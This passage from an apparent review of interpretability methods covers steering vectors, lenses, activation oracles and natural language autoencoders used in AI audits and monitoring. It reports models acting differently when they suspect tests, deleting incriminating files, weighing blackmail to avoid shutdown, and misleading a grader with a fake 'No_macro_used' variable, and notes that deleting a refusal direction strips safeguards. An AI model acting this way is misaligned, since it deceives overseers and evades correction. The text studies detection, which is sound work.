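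The strength α is hard to set. If it is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. One reason is that transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so adding a longer vector shrinks what the model had already computed. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, the original content keeps 89 per cent of its size after rescaling. If the vector is three times as long as the stream, that falls to 32 per cent.

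### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-known use of steering is in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* summarises the audit, saying that measured misalignment had fallen to 0 per cent because the model recognised tests, and that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector revealed a rate of roughly 8 per cent. It adds that SAE features did no better than a vector made from one pair of prompts. The figures match Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, but the full results are more complicated.

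The auditors first trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early training snapshot with the final model. On several misalignment tests, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most. The model seemed to have become more likely to represent the test scenarios as artificial.

The main experiment used 100 synthetic scenarios that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model said that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none of the scenarios. The auditors then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time and at every token. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts.

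All 14 vectors made the model mention testing significantly less, but only some led to misaligned actions. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8 to 9 per cent, and most vectors produced either 1 to 5 per cent or none. As a control, the auditors steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so a general disturbance of the model doesn't explain the result.

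The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Unsteered model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the synthetic scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones. Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than that, especially in the sabotage scenarios. The model's recognition of tests therefore does not fully explain why the rate fell to zero. Anthropic concluded that it accounted for part of the improvement over earlier models.

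The claim about SAEs is based on an uncontrolled comparison, because the auditors gave the SAE vectors a standard length but left the prompt-pair vectors at different lengths. In a separate experiment with longer, automated audits, the two vectors that most clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour were the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the vector from the fictional-versus-real prompt pair. That feature was also discovered using the SAE, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda still rates SAEs highly for discovery.

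### What the 8 per cent does and doesn't prove

The experiment is good evidence that representations related to testing affect how Sonnet 4.5 behaves, and they may do so even when the model doesn't mention testing. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test, while the steered model deleted them. An auditor who only discarded the transcripts that mention testing could miss this effect.

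The 8 per cent figure is the highest of 14 results on a single set of artificial scenarios, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Even if the auditors had tried only one vector, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15 per cent.

The vectors may also have changed more than the model's belief about being tested. Anthropic couldn't rule out that they also contained something about ethics, though it thought this unlikely because the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour. Suppressing the feature for suspicious content could make the model worse at noticing fraud in a real company too, in which case steering would overstate how badly the normal model behaves. The steered model also deleted the files without its usual reasoning about whether it should, which could mean that steering had impaired its judgement.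 The random features show that an arbitrary push of that size doesn't cause misbehaviour, but they can't show what these vectors did.

If the features matter in ordinary operation, they should help predict when an unsteered model will misbehave. The auditors checked this on 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, the features only weakly distinguished misaligned from aligned ones.

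The audit was still useful, because an auditor mainly needed to know whether to trust the score of zero, and the steering results gave good reason to doubt it. Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on later models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

Evaluation awareness has become a more pressing problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test recognition influencing a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema says the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Steering, though flawed, is one of the few ways to get such an estimate.

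### AxBench: steering against simply asking

Steering looks much worse when a developer could simply ask the model for the desired behaviour. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests this on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Each method has to make the model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

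score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. Steering therefore scores 0 if it is too weak for the concept to appear or so strong that it breaks the text.

Prompting averaged about 0.9 out of 2, and fine-tuning methods about 0.6 to 0.7. Among the steering methods, SAE features and simple difference vectors both scored only about 0.2. Wu and colleagues' own steering method, which learns its direction from training examples, did better, at about 0.5.

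Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the SAE result in AxBench was partly due to poor automatic descriptions of the features. They instead matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best 50 matches for each forum, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had scored in AxBench. It still fell short of prompting.

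This is a real improvement, but the comparison somewhat favours the SAE. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could choose concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. A developer who wants one particular behaviour may not find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging how well a method captures a concept, but a developer choosing a tool has no reason to give up that advantage.

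### Predicting which features will steer

A feature that clearly represents a concept may have no effect when used for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only about 0.3 between SAEs' rankings on interpretability and on steering. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Choosing features by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities improved steering by 53 per cent over the best earlier criterion.

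Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported early results on why similar features behave differently. Two features both respond to "green" and promote words related to green. When the researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed its answer to "Red", but suppressing the first left it as "Green". The features behave differently because they connect to different later features. The first feeds features for writing colour codes, and the second feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green instead, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

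To see if this generalises, they put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features improved it to 0.355. In a group of five, the total improvement would move the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4.

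The gain is modest, and ten groups is a tiny sample. The more striking result is probably that the standard way to label features was hardly better than guessing at which one would steer. This can matter a great deal to an auditor. Of several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. Its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others led to features for only discussing it.

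### Side effects and unreliable strength

A steering strength that works in one setting may not work in another. Anthropic tuned its strengths by trial and error, and had to use a lower one in the longer Sonnet 4.5 audits than in the single scenarios to avoid degrading the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering open models towards recognising tests raised a judge's average score for mentions of testing by about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 Think but only about 0.2 in the 32-billion version.

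Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, and ordinary difference vectors may be more predictable. Even so, a developer can't assume that doubling a vector's strength gives more of the same behaviour, or that two safe vectors will be safe together.

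Steering can also change what a model says without changing what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors to four open models as they answered questionnaires about risk and as they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behavior. Similarly, in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, every vector reduced talk of testing but only some affected the model's actions.

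Some side effects of steering are hard to anticipate. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, steering that model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions. A company that wanted a more cheerful assistant probably wouldn't test for that.

### Why steering suits auditors better than products

Adding a vector takes about as little computation as running a linear probe. The obstacle to using steering in production is that a product has to work for every user. For that reason, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as less useful in production, calling it "controlled damage". Even in the web-agent experiment, where steering fixed most of the hallucinated actions, it also broke some valid ones.

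An auditor can tolerate this damage. Anthropic's team could throw away garbled transcripts, compare the rest with random controls and try other vectors, all without affecting a customer. Auditors also need a model to behave as though it isn't being tested, but telling it that it isn't may only make it more suspicious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that models can recognise text written by language models, which rules out most easy ways of making tests more realistic. It says that no other method considered was expected to work better than steering for this purpose.

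Anthropic briefly planned to use steering in a product. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced hidden safeguards against helping people develop frontier AI models. The methods included steering vectors and changes to users' prompts, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After an angry reaction, the company reversed this within 48 hours and visibly routed such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the revision to two days after publication. People objected to the secrecy, so the episode provides little evidence of how well the steering worked.

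### Editing the weights

A developer can make steering permanent by changing the weights. An MLP layer adds W₂a + b₂ to the residual stream, where a is the list of neuron activations. Adding αv to b₂ therefore steers every token in every conversation, with no special software. Adding the matrix vuᵀ to W₂ is more selective. The layer's output becomes

W₂a + b₂ + (u · a)v

so the model still moves along v, but by an amount that depends on the current activations.

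OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to get stuck in loops, better at mathematics by rewriting some of its MLP weights without any training. A widely read blog post in 2026 presented this edit as the start of a new way to program models. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering of this second kind. Astra made the steering direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, much as a researcher would. Training the part that sets the steering strength, which corresponds to u, improved the results further.

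Other editing methods insert or correct individual facts. Orgad and colleagues count such targeted repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability, because retraining is expensive and can cause new problems, but do not yet consider them fully practical. The side effects of a permanent edit are present in every conversation, so the developer has to retest the edited model much as if it were new. People can also use editing to remove safeguards. In some models a single direction controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can delete it.

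## Turning activations into text

Probes and steering vectors both require choosing a concept in advance. An investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong would rather read the activation in words. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, an activation oracle answers questions about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes several short paragraphs. Longer outputs can be more informative, but they take more compute and can contain more made-up details.

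### Words the model is disposed to say

The logit lens, an older method, takes the matrix (W_U) that turns a model's final residual stream into token scores and applies it to activations from earlier layers. Directions change meaning from layer to layer, which the method doesn't account for, so its readings from early layers are uninterpretable.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens (J-lens). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation at layer ℓ and token t, and the outputs are the numbers in the final residual stream at that token or a later one, t′. The team computed these tables on 1,000 prompts and averaged them into one matrix per layer:

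J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

To read an activation h, software replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix:

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm applies the model's usual rescaling before its output, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The top tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

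Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and W_U scores "rabbit" by the first and "carrot" by the second. An activation in a middle layer is (0.2, 1.0), so the logit lens gives "carrot". But the later layers mostly move the second number into the first position, so J has the rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.1). Multiplying J by the activation gives (0.92, 0.14), so the J-lens gives "rabbit".

The averaging matters because an activation's effect on the model's output also depends on the prompt. If the task is to name the opposite of "hot", a representation of "hot" makes the model output "cold". Across a thousand varied prompts, such prompt-specific effects should largely cancel out.

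When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. The J-lens readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token.

The model also appears to use these representations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, it could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests the readings included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour, much as steering did in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The team also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions. "Ethical" and "honest" appeared in the readings, and removing those representations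 largely undid the improvement.

A list of words, however, has no grammar to show how the words relate. In a model inclined to write malicious code, the J-lens gave "secretly" and "trick". An auditor would want to investigate, but couldn't tell from the words alone who is tricking whom, or whether the model is planning a trick or has noticed one. The basic lens also covers only concepts expressed as a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

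The paper's larger claim is that these representations work like a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant in models but is more doubtful about the analogy, warning that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact. The lens can be useful whether or not the analogy holds. One of the commentaries Anthropic invited on the paper includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

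In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of the J-lens, called the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. Some tokens contribute very noisy Jacobians, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words and computes the Jacobians differently, using a method from another variant, the R-lens. In the team's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more computation to use. So many lenses have appeared so quickly that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*.

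### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as part of its prompt and learns to answer questions about it. For example, a researcher can ask what language the text is in, or whether the model being studied represents its situation as a test.

Training a model to answer questions about activations requires questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues built a dataset from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. In one example, the user asks the assistant to make its next response a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The dataset pairs an activation from this conversation with a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions the paradox. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models activation oracles, found that training them on general tasks first improves their answers.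 In one such task, the model receives an activation and learns to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a request to do with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The team thinks the oracles' narrow training data probably made both faults worse.

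A more basic problem is that the question hints at the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. The researcher also has to think of the question first, so oracles are better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding something nobody suspected.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

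A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a question nor a known answer. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Comparing the result with the original gives a training signal, even though nobody knows what the original means. One round works as follows:

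1. Software runs the target on some text, saves an activation h from a middle-to-late layer and rescales it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h (multiplied by a constant) in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one h came from, reads z. A learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.
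4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by supervised learning, with z as the input and h as the correct output. The verbaliser can't be trained this way because it produces words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts to see how the error responds. It is trained by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. For the open models, the verbaliser wrote several explanations of the same activation. If four of them lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first explanation less likely because its error is above average, and the last more likely because its error is below.

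The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that output h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising, because the reconstructor could learn to decode it. The team now begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The team trains the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This brings FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement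 learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from readable text.

The warm start affects the form of the explanations and perhaps their content. The finished verbalisers still write short paragraphs with topic headings, as Opus 4.5 did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's guesses inevitably introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

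### From rabbit to mouse

The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhymes for this couplet before it starts the second line. The NLA's explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus 4.6 does the same.

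To test this, the researchers rewrote the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left everything else alone. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering vector:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They scaled Δ to a chosen fraction α of the length of the target's activation at the line break, then added it at that position only. Taking the difference cancels much of the reconstruction error that both versions share.

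One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked roughly half the time. At α of 0.5 or more, no lines ended in "rabbit" and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but some lines became partly incoherent, such as one ending with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model may spread its plan over several tokens or use it mainly at another layer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction was enough to consistently produce "mouse".

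One weakness of this result is that the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just promote that word wherever it is added, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line in its system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the explanation so that even numbers led to a penalty. The edit didn't include the word "odd" or any particular number, but the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered with a random vector.

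This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the setup is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Russian answers to English questions

In the most useful case, researchers investigated why early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word probably didn't cause the switch.

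The team then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the explanations. Mentions of the language that the model would eventually use appeared well before the switch. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero throughout, so the verbaliser was not just naming languages at random.

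The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect tiny signs of a foreign speaker and reply in the language they suggested. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

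This is a strong result because the evidence that settled it came from outside the NLA. A false explanation would have sent the team on a fruitless search, which is tolerable. The case also shows the NLA's advantage over an oracle, since it is hard to see what question would have led anyone to translated prompts.

### Suspicions that the model doesn't mention

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

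Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often explanations of a model's activations referred to being in a test. The team generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a grading model counted the transcript if at least one explanation made such a reference. This happened in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although the model being tested never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26 per cent for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude.ai.

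The last figure matters because the method magnifies small error rates. If one explanation in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, the method would flag about 22 per cent of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations rules out such frequent errors, at least on similar text. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

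The rates also moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model or changed its prompts. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness increased the rate, and steering against it reduced the rate. When Claude rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA rate only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of being in a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA rate was also lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where it did so.

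### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an investigator tries to find a flaw that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from fabricated research that reward models prefer this. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases, not just list the habits.

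Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while those without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text as the NLA helped agents find individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found explanations that described it as a known reward-model bias.

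The NLA's own training text included none of the fabricated research, but its two models began as copies of the target, so their weights already held that knowledge. This advantage is fair, since a developer auditing its own model can also start from copies of it.

A more serious caveat is that the result depends on the choice of layer. The team used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use, and training several NLAs would take several times as much compute.

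Searching the right data still worked very well without an NLA. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the fabricated research almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data tended to waste searches on data from later stages of training, and NLAs did help them.

Most audits failed even at the best rate here. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 14 per cent if each had a 3 per cent chance. Someone would then have to work out which of the five reports was right.

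### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true

The explanation of the rabbit couplet also contained the quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. This is a confabulation, a false claim about the model or its input that appears in a generated explanation.

Training can reward a confabulation because the loss measures only how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, and a false detail may bring it closer than a true but vague explanation. Suppose an activation from a passage about Korean history is (0.8, 0.6). Given the true explanation "Korean history", the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4), a squared error of 0.08. Given a false claim that the passage cites a particular Korean chronicle, it produces (0.8, 0.5), an error of only 0.01, because the chronicle's name evokes the right period and style. The verbaliser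 therefore learns to name the chronicle. In a similar real example, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that source.

False claims can also survive because an explanation has several paragraphs, and a sentence with little effect on the reconstructor's output barely changes the reward. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. For example, it might recognise signs of a safety test and add that the model suspects one because that would make sense. A linear probe has much less capacity to add such inferences.

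The verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of words carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If there were a code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. Shortening explanations to two or three sentences harmed the reconstruction much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

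To study confabulation, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in each explanation with the passage. Claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The team then deleted claims one at a time and reconstructed the activation each time. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

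Repetition was a more practical guide. Claims that appeared in several of the explanations for a passage's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. This makes sense if confabulated details vary from one token to the next while the subject of the text stays the same. Checking for repetition would not catch a mistake that the verbaliser makes consistently.

Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly level, which suggests that better reconstruction did not make the explanations truer. They did become more informative in other ways, such as revealing a user's occupation, and they agreed well with sparse autoencoder features.

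All these error measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Investigators can't use the text to check a claim that the model suspects a trap, so they need evidence from another method. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the team gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question.

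The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation is reasonable, but the graph supports it much less strongly than it supports the early calculation.

### What a paragraph costs

The verbaliser has to run a language model as large as the target about 500 times, once for each token it writes. On the 27-billion-parameter model that Cunningham and colleagues used to cost their probes, explaining one activation would take roughly 27 trillion operations:

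| Method | Operations for one token's activation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,000 |
| J-lens, watching for one word | 8,000 |
| Linear probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 |
| J-lens, one layer, all 250,000 words in a vocabulary | 2 billion |
| NLA explanation | 27 trillion |

The NLA takes about 70 million times as much computation as the all-layer probe. Explaining every token would take about 500 times as much computation as running the model itself. Measuring evaluation awareness from 50 tokens of a transcript requires generating about 25,000 tokens. The team considers it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

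The J-lens can take as little compute as a probe because the row of W_U · J_ℓ for a given word is a direction with one weight for each number in the activation. Apart from the rescaling step, watching for "trick" is the same calculation as running a linear probe, and it needs no labelled examples. However, the quality of the reading depends on how well the chosen word captures the concept of interest.

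Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. NLAs seem to transfer fairly well between versions of a model that differ only in fine-tuning, though the team didn't study this carefully. If that holds up, a developer wouldn't have to train a new NLA for every update.

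### Text-based monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". It didn't explain this in its written output, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The method suits audits because investigators can choose a few suspicious tokens and check what they find.

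In May 2026 Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. By December, according to Lindsey, the company was running monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Such monitors are urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for an ordinary monitor to check.

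Using an NLA in production may still be practical if a method that needs less compute selects the activations. Suppose a probe flags 10,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations, and an NLA explains ten activations in each. The NLA would write 50 million tokens a day. If the model writes an average of 400 tokens per conversation, that adds 1.25 per cent to the 4 billion tokens the service already generates each day. However, the NLA could not find harms in conversations the probe did not flag.

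Reliability is harder to fix, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A made-up suspicion in a monitor's text wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can usually catch the mistake by reading the conversation. If the text leaves out a real intention, the conversation may not reveal it either, so other safeguards have to work even when the monitor reports no problem.

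## Testing whether an explanation is true

There is no independent record of what a large language model computes, so researchers can't look up whether a generated explanation that mentions a trap, or an attribution graph that shows two routes through a sum, is correct. Plausibility is a poor guide, because people and language models can both find a sensible story in almost any data. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving, and cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and, if wrong, refute.

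### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals significantly predicted emotional situations. The analysis tested each small volume of the scan separately and did not correct for the number of tests. At a 5 per cent threshold, a thousand tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

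*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in AI research. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any analysis that finds a learned mechanism in it is wrong. Yet saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered), probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction (which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm) have all produced convincing results on random networks. Heap and colleagues, for example, found that labels for sparse autoencoder features received similar automatic scores in random and trained transformers.

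The simplest safeguard is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them match.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing results, comparing each with results from 100 random networks. Probes at every layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The third test used a small open model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude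 and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word a distinctive vector, and traces of those vectors remain after the random layers. The probe can then detect words such as "awful" and learn that they go with bad reviews, even if the network computes nothing about sentiment.

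The accuracy of this probe is not evidence that BERT represents sentiment, although BERT may still do so. Even passing the test is only weak evidence for an explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because it rules out just one alternative. To rule out others, a researcher can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from early in training.

### Two circuits that fit the same behaviour

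A more direct test is to intervene on the supposed mechanism. Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by keeping the circuit and replacing everything else, usually by activation patching, to see whether the behaviour remains. They test whether it is necessary by disabling it to see whether the behaviour disappears.

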